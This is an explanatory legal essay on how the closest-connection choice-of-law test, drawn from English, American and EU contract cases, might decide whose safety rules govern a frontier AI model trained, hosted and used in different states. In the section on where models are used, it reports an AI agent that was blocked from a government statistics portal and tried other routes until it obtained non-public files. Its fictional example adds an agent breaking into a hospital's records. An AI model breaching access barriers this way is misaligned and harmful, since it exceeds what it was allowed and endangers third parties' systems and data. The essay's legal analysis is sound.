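# Closest-connection choice of law and frontier AI models: whose safety rules govern a model trained, hosted and used in different states

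## The question and the example used throughout

Choice of law is how a court decides which state's law to apply to a dispute connected with several states. It is part of private international law, also called conflict of laws. When the parties to a cross-border contract have not chosen a law for it, many courts apply the law with which the contract has its closest and most real connection, weighing facts such as where the parties reside and where they perform the contract. "State" in this field means a country or a member of a federation, since Texas and New York have separate contract laws just as Ireland and Germany do. "US state" means only a state of the United States.

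A frontier model is one of the largest general-purpose AI models; three US state laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training. Governments have begun to write safety rules for these models. A company may train a model in one state, run it in another and sell it in a third, and each state may have its own rules. Legal work on AI has mostly concerned what the rules should contain, and much less of it has addressed whose rules apply. In *AI and Private International Law*, Svantesson compares this with data privacy, where lawyers also turned to cross-border questions late, often after disappointment with enforcement abroad.

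### Why a frontier model has no single location

A truck is in one place at a time, and the police there can stop it. A model is harder to assign to one place, because several companies in several places help make and run it.

The developer alone can have ties to two or three places. A corporation exists under the law of the state that chartered it, but its head office is often somewhere else. Many American technology companies, for example, are chartered in Delaware and have their headquarters in California. The managers may decide on a release in yet another office.

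Training takes place wherever the processors are. The developer runs large amounts of data through a cluster of these specialized chips, which adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 in Abilene, Texas, on Oracle's cloud. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, from the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centers, lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user, and estimates the site's capacity as equal to about a million of Nvidia's H100 processors. The machines and the model therefore have different owners. Training may not stay at a single site. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that limits on power and cooling are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 processors beyond what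 one data center can hold, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that join sites in different regions. A developer that trains a model this way could have parts of one training run on both sides of a border.

Once a model is trained, anyone who holds its weights can copy them to suitable servers anywhere. General-purpose models therefore move between jurisdictions easily, as *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out, while older single-task systems mostly stayed in one jurisdiction with their data and equipment. Some developers publish the weights, and the model is then wherever somebody has downloaded it. Suppose a developer trained its model on the personal data of EU residents and probably broke EU data protection law in doing so, and an unrelated party then trains the finished model a little further for some local purpose.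 The paper leaves open how an EU regulator should treat that second party.

Inference, the running of a trained model to answer a request, can happen in a different place for each request. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers Anthropic's Claude models through routing rules that it calls inference profiles. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* describes a "global" profile under which a request made in Ireland may run in any of the company's commercial regions worldwide. AWS also documents a narrower EU profile for a later Claude model, which spreads requests over six regions, in Sweden, France, Italy, Spain, Ireland and Germany. Copies of the same weights therefore have to be available in six countries. Customers can sometimes restrict where inference runs. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that providers offer at the inference stage, describes an Anthropic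 setting with two values, "us" and "global". Customers and providers therefore partly choose the place of inference, for reasons that may include speed, spare capacity or law.

A model's users can be anywhere with an internet connection, and it can harm people who don't use it. This matters most with agents, programs in which a model takes actions such as browsing websites or running code without a person directing each step. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. White, in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach*, relays the account of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, that the agent was researching medical statistics, was blocked, and tried other ways to get the data, obtaining both public and non-public files. Investigators had found no sign that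 it reached personal information. OpenAI was running the agent itself in an internal evaluation, and the Australian agency had not bought or deployed it.

### Which court, which law, which regulator

"Who has jurisdiction over the Medicare breach?" could mean at least three things: which court may hear a claim, which state's law that court would apply, or which government agency may investigate and impose penalties.

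Courts answer the first two separately. A judge in New York may accept a case and then decide it under English law, with expert witnesses to explain what English law is. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) treats the distinction as foundational: a court's authority to hear the case is a matter of procedure, while the choice of the applicable law belongs to private international law. That second body of rules, as *Private International Law and Artificial Intelligence* defines it, determines which country's law applies to cross-border private relationships, such as contracts and torts. (A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can sue.)

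A regulator, by contrast, can ordinarily apply only its own state's statutes, so it does not choose among several states' laws. It asks whether its statute applies to the conduct and whether it can make the company comply.

International lawyers distinguish three kinds of jurisdiction. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) takes the terms from the *Restatement (Fourth)*, a 2018 summary of US foreign relations law by the American Law Institute, a private body whose restatements American courts often cite. A state has jurisdiction to prescribe when it may make law for the persons or conduct in question, jurisdiction to adjudicate when it may apply law to them through its courts or tribunals, and jurisdiction to enforce when it may compel compliance. To fine a foreign developer, a regulator needs the power to enforce, and its legislature must have had the power to prescribe.

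Under the *Restatement (Fourth)*, a state needs only a "genuine connection" with a subject to legislate on it, and territory or nationality will usually supply one. The sections on territory, reproduced on the open casebook platform H2O, cover conduct within a state and conduct elsewhere that has a substantial effect there. Several states can easily qualify at once. After the Medicare breach, the United States could rely on its connection to the company and Australia on the effects within its territory, and neither claim would defeat the other.

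Ryngaert complains that the drafters did not properly define "genuine connection". Some links to a territory are surely too weak to count. Ryngaert doubts, for instance, whether a foreign company gives the United States a genuine connection merely by clearing a dollar payment through an American bank account. A similar doubt could arise about a copy of a model's weights stored for an afternoon on a rented server.

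Customary international law also does not clearly rank the states that do qualify. The previous *Restatement*, from 1987, treated it as a rule of international law that even a state with a connection must not regulate where doing so would be unreasonable. The 2018 version keeps reasonableness only as a principle for interpreting American statutes. Ryngaert accepts that too few states had followed the older rule to make it binding custom, but still thinks that general principles such as non-intervention and proportionality limit a state's reach to some extent. Even on that view, a court would decide whether one state had gone too far, without identifying which state had the best claim.

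A state can also have legal authority over a data center without practical control of it. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) note in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that three governments may assert authority over the same data center: the one where it stands, the one where its operator has its headquarters, and the one whose residents' data it stores. Their ability to access the data or restrict the computing depends on enforcement power, international agreements and the company's willingness to cooperate. Of the 775 data center projects outside the United States in the paper's dataset, American companies operated 18%, but those projects made up 48% of the total investment value. These figures are rough because they rely on public announcements and use investment as a proxy for computing capacity, but they suggest that a country will often have to share authority over the data centers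 it hosts.

### Private law and public law

Private law deals with claims between people or companies, such as a customer suing a developer over a faulty service or a hospital suing whoever damaged its computers. Public law covers duties that people and companies owe to a state, which officials enforce with orders, fines and sometimes prosecutions.

Choice-of-law rules developed for private claims. The EU's regulations on which law governs contracts and harm cover civil and commercial matters but not administrative ones. Private law also gives companies wide freedom to choose the governing law. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), an analysis of the terms of generative AI services, found that every provider it examined except DeepSeek identified the EU as the applicable jurisdiction and accepted the consumer's local laws, and that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft named Ireland in particular. Such a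 clause is an agreement between a provider and its customer, and no government is a party to it.

The two kinds of law do meet, sometimes in the same document. According to the same analysis, the French developer Mistral forbade its customers to report any "serious incident" to an authority unless the applicable AI laws required it. Mistral used a private contract to try to limit what people tell a public body, but under the contract's own exception a statutory duty to report would prevail.

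### Safety duties, incident reports and liability

Rules about the safety of frontier models also apply at different times, and the time affects which places have any connection with the matter.

Advance safety duties apply before anything has gone wrong. A statute may require a developer to assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, or to publish a plan for managing such risks and then follow it. The developer owes these duties to the state, and there is no victim yet, so the only places to consider are where the company is based, where it trains the model, and where it plans to release it.

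Incident reporting law requires a company to tell an authority what happened, generally within a deadline, whether or not anyone sues. The Medicare breach shows why reporting is a separate subject from compensation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents the government released. The agent got in early on June 19, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by August 12. On September 10 the company emailed an inbox for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, and staff there found the message the next day. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email. Any compensation Australia might one day recover would not have helped officials close the hole in June. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reports that laws the government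 plans for 2027 may require AI companies to report such breaches.

Liability for harm comes last, and it is where the victim's location matters most obviously. Much of it is private law, enforced through suits for damages, but a break-in may also be a crime. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) quotes an Australian lawyer, Blaine Hattie, on why a prosecution would be difficult. An agent is not a legal person and cannot intend or know anything, so the prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed it had the required intention or knowledge, even though the agent may have done something nobody foresaw. A civil claim can rest on carelessness, which is usually easier to prove.

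Pathak (2026), in *Private Law Challenges of AI-Generated Content in Cross-Border Digital Markets*, describes a liability case similarly spread across countries: a system trained on American data, hosted on a Chinese platform and used by someone in India produces a fake video that defames a French citizen. Pathak concludes that, at present, the governing law is "none". Taken literally, that is too strong, because a court that accepts the claim will apply some law, even if only its own. But courts in the four countries might well apply different laws, and Pathak is right that the victim could be left without a workable remedy. The case concerns only liability, not what the developer should have done before release or whom it should have told afterwards.

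### The example

The following case is fictional. It involves a developer of a frontier model, a business that buys access to the model, and a hospital.

| Place | What connects it to the case |
|---|---|
| Delaware | The developer is a Delaware corporation. |
| California | The developer has its headquarters here and decides here when to release a model. Its terms with the customer choose California law. |
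| Texas | The developer trains the model here. |
| Ireland | The developer serves the model to the customer from here. |
| New York | The business customer is here. |
| Germany | The customer's AI agent, which runs on the model, breaks into the records system of a hospital here. |

The terms are a contract between the developer and the customer. The hospital has no contract with either of them.

Most of this example has a counterpart in current practice. OpenAI's training site in Abilene resembles the Texas one, and Ireland is among the places from which AWS serves Claude. The break-in resembles the Medicare breach in Australia, except that the agent there belonged to the developer, whereas here a customer stands between the developer and the hospital. That difference will matter for liability and reporting, because a court or regulator might want to examine the conduct of both companies.

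The two companies use the California clause to try to settle on one law for their dealings with each other. Without it, a court using the closest-connection test would also have chosen one law, after weighing the places in the table against each other. The question is whether safety regulation needs one law.

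## How the closest-connection test finds a contract's governing law

The closest-connection test is one way to identify a contract's proper law, the law that governs it. In *Amin Rasheed Shipping Corporation v Kuwait Insurance Company* (1983), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, Lord Diplock said that the proper law determines how to interpret the contract, whether it is valid, how the parties must perform it, and what follows if one of them fails to. Which law governs can decide a case, because a clause that is valid in one state may be void in another.

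English judges developed the test, mostly in disputes about ships and cargo. Courts in Singapore and several other countries whose law comes from England's still use it in that form. England now follows an EU regulation it kept after Brexit, and many American courts follow one of the American Law Institute's restatements.

Earlier courts often followed a simpler rule and applied the law of the place where the parties made the contract. The American Law Institute adopted this rule in its first *Restatement of Conflict of Laws* in 1934, along with a second rule that applied the law of the place of performance to questions about performance. The rules were less certain than they looked. When two companies negotiated by post, a court had to work out which letter completed the contract and where the sender had mailed it, and that place might have nothing to do with the companies' deal. The place-of-performance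 rule gave no clear answer when the parties were to perform in several states.

### The three steps

The standard wording of the closest-connection test comes from *Bonython v Commonwealth of Australia*, a dispute over bonds. Queensland borrowed money in 1895 and promised to repay it in Brisbane, Sydney, Melbourne or London, as each bondholder preferred. When the bonds fell due in 1945, an Australian pound was worth less than a British one, and bondholders wanted British pounds. The case went to the Privy Council in London, then Australia's final court of appeal. Lord Simonds defined the proper law as the system of law by reference to which the parties made the contract, or the one with which the transaction has its "closest and most real connection". The court held that Queensland law governed, so "pounds" meant Australian pounds, even for a bondholder who collected in London.

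The definition has two parts, the parties' intention and the transaction's connections, which later courts turned into three steps. The Singapore Court of Appeal set them out in *JIO Minerals FZC and others v Mineral Enterprises Ltd* (2010). The court first checks whether the contract expressly names a law. If it doesn't, the court asks whether it can infer a choice from the parties' intentions. If it can't, it looks for the law with the closest and most real connection to the transaction.

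The first step is usually quick, but it can go wrong when the parties borrow a clause that does not fit their deal, as in the House of Lords case *Compagnie Tunisienne de Navigation S.A. v Compagnie d'Armement Maritime S.A.* (1970). A Tunisian company had hired French shipowners to carry oil between two Tunisian ports in several shipments over nine months. The brokers in Paris used an English printed form meant for a single voyage by one tanker. One clause chose the law of the flag of the vessel carrying the goods. But the owners could use any suitable ship that they owned, controlled or chartered, so the ships might fly different flags, and the dispute did not concern any particular voyage. Lord Reid suspected that the broker had never read the clause, and concluded that the clause did not settle the governing law.

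At the second step, a court looks for a choice of law that the parties made without writing it down. In *JIO Minerals*, an Indian mining company bought half the shares of a company based in Ajman, one of the United Arab Emirates, and later wanted its money back. The investment agreement had no clause choosing a governing law. The Ajman company was attractive mainly because a separate agreement, governed by the law of Ajman, gave it rights over iron ore mines in Indonesia. The investor had received a copy of that agreement, and the offer letter referred to it three times. The Singapore Court of Appeal inferred that both sides meant UAE law to govern the investment too. The two men behind the company, who were in Indonesia like the mines, argued that the contract had its closest connection there. The court did not reach that argument, which belongs to the third step.

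An agreement to settle disputes in a particular city is more contested evidence. The oil contract provided for arbitration in London, and the Tunisian company argued that this alone made English law the proper law unless the parties had agreed on another. The Court of Appeal agreed, but the House of Lords reversed its decision. According to a British case-law site's summary of *Compagnie Tunisienne de Navigation SA v Compagnie d'Armement Maritime SA*, the judges saw no problem with English arbitrators having to apply French law.

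Sometimes the evidence rules out one choice of law without establishing another. In *Pacific Recreation Pte Ltd v S Y Technology Inc* (2008), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered a deed with no choice-of-law clause. Some factors weighed against an implied choice of Chinese law but did not support a choice of Singapore law, so the court had to apply the closest-connection test.

The second and third steps are hard to separate because the same facts are evidence in both, and older judges made little effort to separate them. In a 1937 case that Lord Diplock quotes in *Amin Rasheed*, Lord Atkin wrote that where the parties had expressed no intention, the court would presume one from the terms and circumstances. Lord Reid said in the oil case that if no intention appears, the court stops asking about intention and decides for itself which country or system of law is closest. Lord Reid's account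 better describes the third step, since companies that never thought about the question had no intention to discover.

### Which facts count, and for how much

The usual connecting factors are the parties' residence and places of business, the places where they negotiated and signed the contract, the place of performance, the place and currency of payment, the location of any property involved, the language and standard form of the contract, and the place for settling disputes. In shipping cases, the ship's flag is also a factor.

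Counting factors would be a poor way to apply the test, though popular accounts sometimes describe it as a count in which the state with the most factors wins. A single fact can produce several factors. An Italian shipowner, for example, is likely to have an Italian office, a ship under the Italian flag and an Italian bank account, and it would be odd to score each of these separately. Other factors arise by chance. Lord Reid gave little importance to the English language and English form of the oil contract, which were simply what the broker had to hand.

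Even a prominent fact may carry little weight when examined. The Court of Appeal's *The Assunzione* (1953) arose from a postwar exchange of food between France and Italy. A French state grain agency chartered the *Assunzione*, an Italian ship owned by two brothers with businesses in Genoa and Naples, to carry wheat from Dunkirk to Italy. The wheat arrived in Venice damaged and with some missing, and the agency sued the owners in England. At first both sides were willing to argue the case under either French or Italian law. When it emerged that Italian law contained provisions unfavourable to the agency, the agency insisted on French law.

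The agency's counsel relied heavily on the contract's heading, "Paris, 7th October 1949". Lord Justice Singleton looked at how the parties had reached agreement. Brokers in Paris and Genoa had settled most of the terms by correspondence over the two days before the contract was signed in Paris. The place of signing would have mattered more if both businesses had had their headquarters there.

The remaining facts divided almost evenly between France and Italy. The charterer was French, the parties had signed in Paris, loading took place in France, and the bills of lading (the receipts for the cargo) were in French. The owners and the ship were Italian, and the wheat was going to Italy. The printed form was in English, which favoured neither French nor Italian law. According to the headnote in Lloyd's Law Reports (1953), the charterer was also to pay the freight, and any demurrage (a charge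 for delaying the ship), in Italy and in Italian currency. These payment terms helped decide the question, and the court applied Italian law.

In *Coast Lines v Hudig and Veder*, decided in 1972, an English company chartered the *Grangefield*, a British-flagged cargo ship, to a Dutch company for a voyage from the Netherlands to Ireland. According to PastPaperHero's case summary for law students, the parties signed in Rotterdam on an English form that referred to pounds sterling. A badly corroded pipe let water in and ruined the cargo of bleaching earth. The cargo's owners sued the shipowner, who admitted liability and then tried to recover the money from the Dutch charterer, relying on a clause that limited the shipowner's responsibility for an unseaworthy ship.

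English law would enforce that clause, but Dutch law would not, because the Netherlands applied the Hague Rules, an international code on sea carriage, to cargo leaving Dutch ports, whatever the contract said. The choice of law therefore nearly decided who would pay. The Court of Appeal held that English law governed, chiefly because of the ship's flag, its English ownership, the English language and form, and the references to sterling.

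The charterer stood to lose the protection of Dutch rules that its own state regarded as compulsory, but the court did not treat this as a reason to choose Dutch law. PastPaperHero reports the opposite inference, that businesses that agree on a clause probably don't intend to place their contract under a law that would void it. This reasoning is sensible between two companies, but it shows that the test has little to do with protecting anyone else. The more of a contract a state's law would invalidate, the weaker the case that the parties had that law in mind. When a court must apply a state's compulsory rules regardless of the proper law is a separate question.

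### Does performance break a tie?

Summaries of the test often include a tie rule, under which factors relating to performance outweigh those relating to form if the connecting factors balance. The place of delivery, for instance, would count for more than the place of signing. The rationale is reasonable, since the parties made the contract to have something done, but the rule has only modest support in the cases.

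| | *The Assunzione* | *Compagnie Tunisienne* | *Coast Lines* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier's home | Italy | France | England |
| Charterer's home | France | Tunisia | Netherlands |
| Place of signing | Paris | Paris | Rotterdam |
| Place of carriage | France to Italy | Within Tunisia | Netherlands to Ireland |
| Payment | In Italy, in lire | In Paris, in francs | Sterling |
| Law applied | Italian | French | English |

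*The Assunzione* best fits a rule favouring the place of performance, because payment is part of performance and it prevailed over a signature in Paris and documents in French. But the main performance, carrying the wheat, began in one country and ended in another, so the rule could have decided the case only if the court also knew which part of performance mattered. The judges also had another tiebreaker. In *Coast Lines*, the Court of Appeal cited Lord Justice Hodson's judgment in *The Assunzione* for the proposition that, with this type of contract, "other things being equal, the law of the ship should govern". That rule relies on a ship's registered nationality and favours the carrier's side wherever the voyage goes.

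*Coast Lines* fits the tie rule poorly. No loading or unloading took place in England, and two of the facts that counted towards English law, the language and the printed form, are clearly matters of form. In the oil case the place of performance was Tunisia, which counted towards French law only because the arbitrators and both parties had treated Tunisia and France as having the same legal system. Lord Reid was uneasy about this and reserved his opinion on whether a court should treat two independent countries as one.

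All three courts applied the law of the carrier's home, which was also the law of the place or currency of payment. The table cannot show which of these facts mattered most, because they led to the same law in every case. A cautious reading is that the tie rule is a rule of thumb. A lawyer could cite it as a reason for preferring one law, but would be unwise to promise a client that it will decide the case.

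### The American version: contacts and policies

The American Law Institute replaced its 1934 Restatement with the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws* in 1971. A Restatement has no legal force of its own, but courts in many US states have adopted this one for contracts. Under section 188, if the parties have not effectively chosen a governing law, the court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the transaction and the parties.

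Section 188 lists the contacts a court should consider: the place of contracting, the place of negotiation, the place of performance, the location of the contract's subject matter, and the places where the parties live, do business or are incorporated. The court should weigh them by their importance to the issue in dispute. If the parties negotiated and were to perform in the same state, that state's law will usually govern. According to the official commentary, the place of contracting means little by itself. The place of performance also carries little weight if it was uncertain when the parties signed, or if one party's performance is split about equally between states whose laws differ on the point.

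So far this resembles the English test. The larger difference lies in section 6, which contains the principles that a court must use when it evaluates the contacts. A court first follows any choice-of-law instruction in its own state's statutes, within constitutional limits. Otherwise it considers:

- the needs of the interstate and international systems
- the relevant policies of its own state
- the relevant policies of other interested states, and how strong their interests are on this issue
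- the parties' justified expectations
- the basic policies of the field of law concerned
- certainty, predictability and uniformity of result
- how easy it will be to identify and apply the law

The policies let a judge consider more than where things happened. On the facts of *Coast Lines*, an American court could ask what purpose the Dutch rule served. If it was meant to protect cargo owners with no say in the contract, the Netherlands might have little interest in a dispute between a shipowner and a charterer who had agreed how to divide the risk. The parties' expectations would then favour enforcing their clause. If the rule was also meant to protect Dutch charterers, the Netherlands would have a stronger interest. The English test in 1972 did not explicitly include this inquiry, although the connections a judge counted might sometimes have served as a proxy for it.

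The *Restatement (Second)* also works issue by issue, so one state's law could decide whether a contract is valid and another's could decide the damages. English judges preferred a single proper law for the whole contract. According to Baatz (2009), the 1980 Rome Convention, the European treaty that came before the present EU rules, let a court apply a different law to a severable part of a contract, but only exceptionally. Lawyers call this splitting *dépeçage*.

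### The European version: the performer's home

European governments wanted courts in different countries to reach the same answer about which law governs a contract. Giuliano and Lagarde, in the official report on the Rome Convention, trace the project to a meeting of national experts that the European Commission convened in February 1969. The convention kept closest connection as the general principle and added presumptions about which country has that connection.

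The convention's main presumption was that a contract was most closely connected with the country where the party giving the "characteristic performance" had its principal place of business. In most commercial contracts, one side pays and the other does something for the money. Payment is much the same in every contract, so the other side's obligation, such as delivering goods, insuring a ship or giving advice, is what distinguishes one type of contract from another. Baatz notes that for sales and insurance the characteristic performance is usually not the payment of the price or premium. The place of payment, which helped to tip the balance in *The Assunzione*, would therefore carry little weight in this presumption.

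The Rome I Regulation took over for contracts made from December 17, 2009. Article 4 begins with fixed rules for eight types of contract. For example, a sale of goods is governed by the law of the seller's habitual residence, and a contract for services by that of the service provider's. If a contract is outside the list or falls under several entries, the court uses the habitual residence of the party giving the characteristic performance. A company's habitual residence is its place of central administration, but if a branch made the contract in the course of its operations, or is responsible for performing it, the branch's location counts instead.

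A court may depart from these answers only if all the circumstances make it clear that the contract is "manifestly more closely connected" with another country. Closest connection, once the general test, is now an exception. Courts apply it directly only when they cannot identify a characteristic performance, as when two companies swap similar goods. The regulation has separate rules for consumers, employees, passengers, insurance and the carriage of goods.

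### The place of performance and the home of the performer

"Performance" appears in all three versions, but it means something different in the European one. An English or American judge who gives weight to the place of performance asks where the parties were to do what they promised. A European judge asks who was to carry out the characteristic performance, and then where that party is based. In the oil case, the two approaches lead to different countries because the shipowners were French but performed in Tunisia.

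This was deliberate. Giuliano and Lagarde explain that once a court knows who gives the characteristic performance, it no longer has to find the place of performance or choose among several. A company has one central administration even if it works in twenty countries, and the other party can find out where that is before signing.

Under the American rule for services, by contrast, the law of the state where the contract requires most of the services to be performed usually governs (*Restatement (Second)*, section 196). A German court could therefore correctly apply the provider's home law to a contract, while an American court could correctly apply the law of the place of work to the same contract.

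In *Definitely Maybe (Touring) Ltd v Marek Lieberberg Konzertagentur GmbH*, decided in England in 2001, an English company had contracted to supply the rock band Oasis for concerts in Germany. The guitarist Noel Gallagher did not appear, and the German promoter refused to pay the full fee. The Rome Convention's presumption favored English law because the characteristic performance was the English company's. The judge applied German law instead, finding that the contract was more closely connected with Germany, where the band was to play and the promoter was to organize and advertise the concerts. The promoter would have had a harder case under Rome I, which requires a "manifestly" closer connection.

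Even experienced traders shipping physical goods along a known route can disagree about where their contract is to be performed. *Conflict of Laws*, a review of Singapore decisions, describes a case about sulphur that a ship unloaded in Senegal. One party argued that the High Court should not have given weight to the unloading, because the relevant place of performance under that kind of shipping contract was Singapore. The appeal court upheld the High Court's approach, under which Senegalese law governed.

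### Is the test too unpredictable?

Critics of the closest-connection test commonly complain that nobody can predict what a judge will decide. The cases partly support this. In the oil case, the arbitrators chose French law, the trial judge agreed, the Court of Appeal disagreed, and the House of Lords restored the choice of French law.

*Amin Rasheed* is perhaps a better illustration. A Liberian company with its head office in Dubai insured a small cargo vessel with a Kuwaiti insurer. The insurer issued the policy in Kuwait and was to pay claims there, but the policy was in English and closely followed a Lloyd's of London form attached to the English Marine Insurance Act of 1906. The company could sue in London only if English law governed the policy. The four lower-court judges who considered whether it did split evenly, partly because they disagreed about whether a contract's connections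 are with a place or with a body of law. The House of Lords decided that English law governed, since the policy was hard to make sense of without the 1906 Act and Kuwait had no marine insurance legislation when the insurer issued it. The company still lost, because the Lords thought Kuwait was a suitable place to sue.

The defence of the test is that a fixed rule provides certainty but gives bad answers in unusual cases. The Singapore Court of Appeal, writing about which court should hear a case but extending the point to law in general, warned that "there is no mechanistic method" and that adopting one would cause great injustice. Parties who want certainty can also get it easily by adding a sentence to the contract choosing the governing law. This option suits companies with lawyers better than people who sign a standard form that somebody else drafted, though the two companies in the oil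 case had such a sentence and still litigated.

American reformers have moved somewhat towards rules. The *Restatement (Second)* asks judges to weigh at least five contacts against seven policies, two of which, predictability and respect for other states' interests, may conflict. Critics complain that a judge can justify almost any result this way. The American Law Institute has been preparing a *Restatement (Third)* since 2014, and its members have approved parts of it in draft. Under the drafts, a court first decides which states' laws extend to the facts and then, if more than one does, which has priority. The drafts also include more specific rules for common situations. As of 2026, most courts that apply a Restatement still use the second.

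Europe's firmer rules can also produce odd results. Under Rome I, the law of the carrier's habitual residence governs a contract for the carriage of goods if the place of loading, the place of delivery or the customer's residence is also in that country. Otherwise the law of the agreed place of delivery applies, again unless another country has a manifestly closer connection. On the facts of *The Assunzione*, this leads to Italian law, as in 1953. On the facts of *Coast Lines*, with an English carrier, a Dutch charterer and a voyage from Rotterdam to Drogheda, the starting point is Irish law, which neither side had argued for.

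## Applying the test to a frontier model

Courts use the closest-connection test to find the law of a contract, so applying it to the safety of a frontier model is an experiment. In the fictional example, the developer's terms specify California law. That would settle a billing dispute between the developer and its New York customer at the first step. But neither the hospital in Germany nor any regulator agreed to those terms, so the test has to start at the third step, with the connecting factors.

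### Counting the factors

Seven facts connect the model to six places. The developer is incorporated in Delaware, and its headquarters are in California, where it decided to release the model. The model was trained in Texas, and its weights and inference are hosted in Ireland. The customer is in New York and the victim is in Germany. If each fact counts for one point, California has two points and the other five places have one each.

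That lead depends on scoring the headquarters and the release decision separately. A judge would probably treat them as one fact, like the Italian shipowner's office and bank account in Italy, because the same managers in the same building account for both. Counting them once leaves six places tied at one point each. They would be separate facts if a company headquartered in California left release decisions to a laboratory in London, but then seven places would tie.

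The list is also open to argument. Someone arguing for Irish law could count storing the weights and running inference separately, since they are different activities, while someone arguing for California law could add the place where the developer's staff test the model.

### What would count as performance

The tie rule, which prefers performance to form, does little more here than eliminate Delaware, because a corporate charter is plainly a matter of form. "Performance" could still mean any of four things:

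- training the model, which gave it the abilities that the agent used (Texas)
- serving the model, which is what the customer pays for (Ireland)
- using the model, which set the agent to work (New York)
- the effect of that use, which is the break-in (Germany)

The European version of the test instead points to the performer's home. If the developer sells the service itself, its home is California, where it has its central administration. If an Irish branch is responsible for performing the contract, the home is Ireland. The American rule for services also points to Ireland, since the developer does the work there.

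Copyright lawyers face much the same ambiguity. In tort claims, EU rules on jurisdiction make the place of the causal event important. Milejska (2026), in *Copyright law in European Union law and artificial intelligence*, notes that a court could place this event at the developer's head office, at the servers that trained the model, or wherever a user typed the prompt. In the example, these places are California, Texas and probably New York.

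The closest-connection test is easier to apply to contracts, because the parties' promises establish what each side must do before anyone asks which law governs. A safety duty comes from a statute, so a court would need to know which statute applied before it could say what the developer had to do. The place of performance depends on that duty, since a developer performs a duty to test a model wherever its testers work and a duty to stop a misbehaving agent wherever somebody can shut the agent down.

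### What each factor is worth

If counting the factors fails, a court has to weigh them. Three questions about each factor seem relevant to safety: whether it shows where the people who control the risk are, whether it shows where the people who bear the risk are, and how easily the developer could move it. The third matters because a developer that can easily move a factor can choose its own regulator.

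| Factor | Follows control of the risk? | Follows who bears the risk? | Cost to the developer of moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | No | No | Low |
| Headquarters | Mostly | No | High, if the staff must move too |
| Release decision | Yes | No | Low |
| Training compute | Partly | No | High for an existing site, lower for the next run |
| Weights and inference | Partly | No | Low |
| Customer | Partly | Partly | High, since it means giving up sales |
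| Victim | No | Yes | The developer cannot move it |

Incorporation is the weakest factor. Its one merit is certainty, because a company has only one state of incorporation and anyone can look it up. But shareholders can move a company's incorporation without moving any employees, as Tesla's did in 2024 when they voted to leave Delaware for Texas. Milejska assumes that a developer normally trains its models at its registered office, but the developer in the example has only a registered office in Delaware and does nothing else there.

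Headquarters is a much better factor. The managers work there, often alongside the researchers who know most about the model, and a regulator in the same state can summon them. A company could open a nominal office in another state for very little money, so the factor is useful only if "headquarters" means the place where managers actually work.

The release decision is the factor most closely tied to control, because it is the developer's last chance to keep a dangerous model from the public. It is also hard to locate, since executives might make it on a video call from several cities, and a company that wanted a different law could hold the call from abroad. A sensible rule would presume that the decision is made at headquarters unless there is good evidence otherwise, which is another reason to score the release decision and headquarters as one factor.

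The location of the training compute has some appeal for regulators, because a site with hundreds of thousands of processors is hard to hide and inspectors can visit it. But the people who direct the training may be far away, and another company may own the machines, as Oracle does at Abilene. People who live near the data center are also no more exposed to a break-in at a German hospital than anyone else.

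Whoever runs the inference servers has real but blunt control over the agent, because they can switch it off. If the Irish authorities learned of the attack while it was happening, they might be able to stop it sooner than anyone in California. But the next request may run in another country, even if nobody has decided to avoid Irish law.

The customer gave the agent its task and probably its passwords, so New York has some claim based on control. But a frontier developer has thousands of customers, and this factor points to New York only because the example mentions one of them.

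Germany has the strongest claim in fairness, since the hospital had no part in any of the decisions. But nobody could have known before release that the victim would be German. If the victim's location determines which law applies, courts can use that law afterwards to decide who pays, but the developer can't know in advance which state's testing rules to follow and would have to follow all of them.

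### Three weightings

Suppose a court had ten points to distribute. The first set of weights below favors control of the risk, the second the people who may be harmed, and the third the physical equipment. The numbers are invented, and a reader may prefer others.

| Factor | Place | Control | Harm | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Delaware | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Headquarters | California | 2 | 1 | 1 |
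| Release decision | California | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Training compute | Texas | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Weights and inference | Ireland | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Customer | New York | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Victim | Germany | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Leader** | | **California, 6** | **Germany, 4** | **Texas, 4** |

The three sets of weights lead to three different laws, but the results are not equally robust. Under the control weights, Ireland is the runner-up with two points, and California would still win if the court ignored the headquarters. Under the harm weights, Germany leads New York by one point, and moving one point from the victim to the customer reverses the result. Under the equipment weights, moving one point from training to inference changes the result from Texas to Ireland.

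A court could also weigh both control and harm. If harm receives a share *w* of the total weight and control receives the rest, California scores 6 − 4*w* and Germany scores 4*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is 0.75, so German law would apply only if harm received more than three-quarters of the weight. With these numbers, a court that weighed the two about equally should therefore apply California law.

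The harm weights also have a perverse effect, because each victim's claim to its own law weakens as the agent does damage in more countries. If the agent breaks into a second hospital, this one in France, Germany and France have to share the victim's four points. Each then has two, and New York wins with three.

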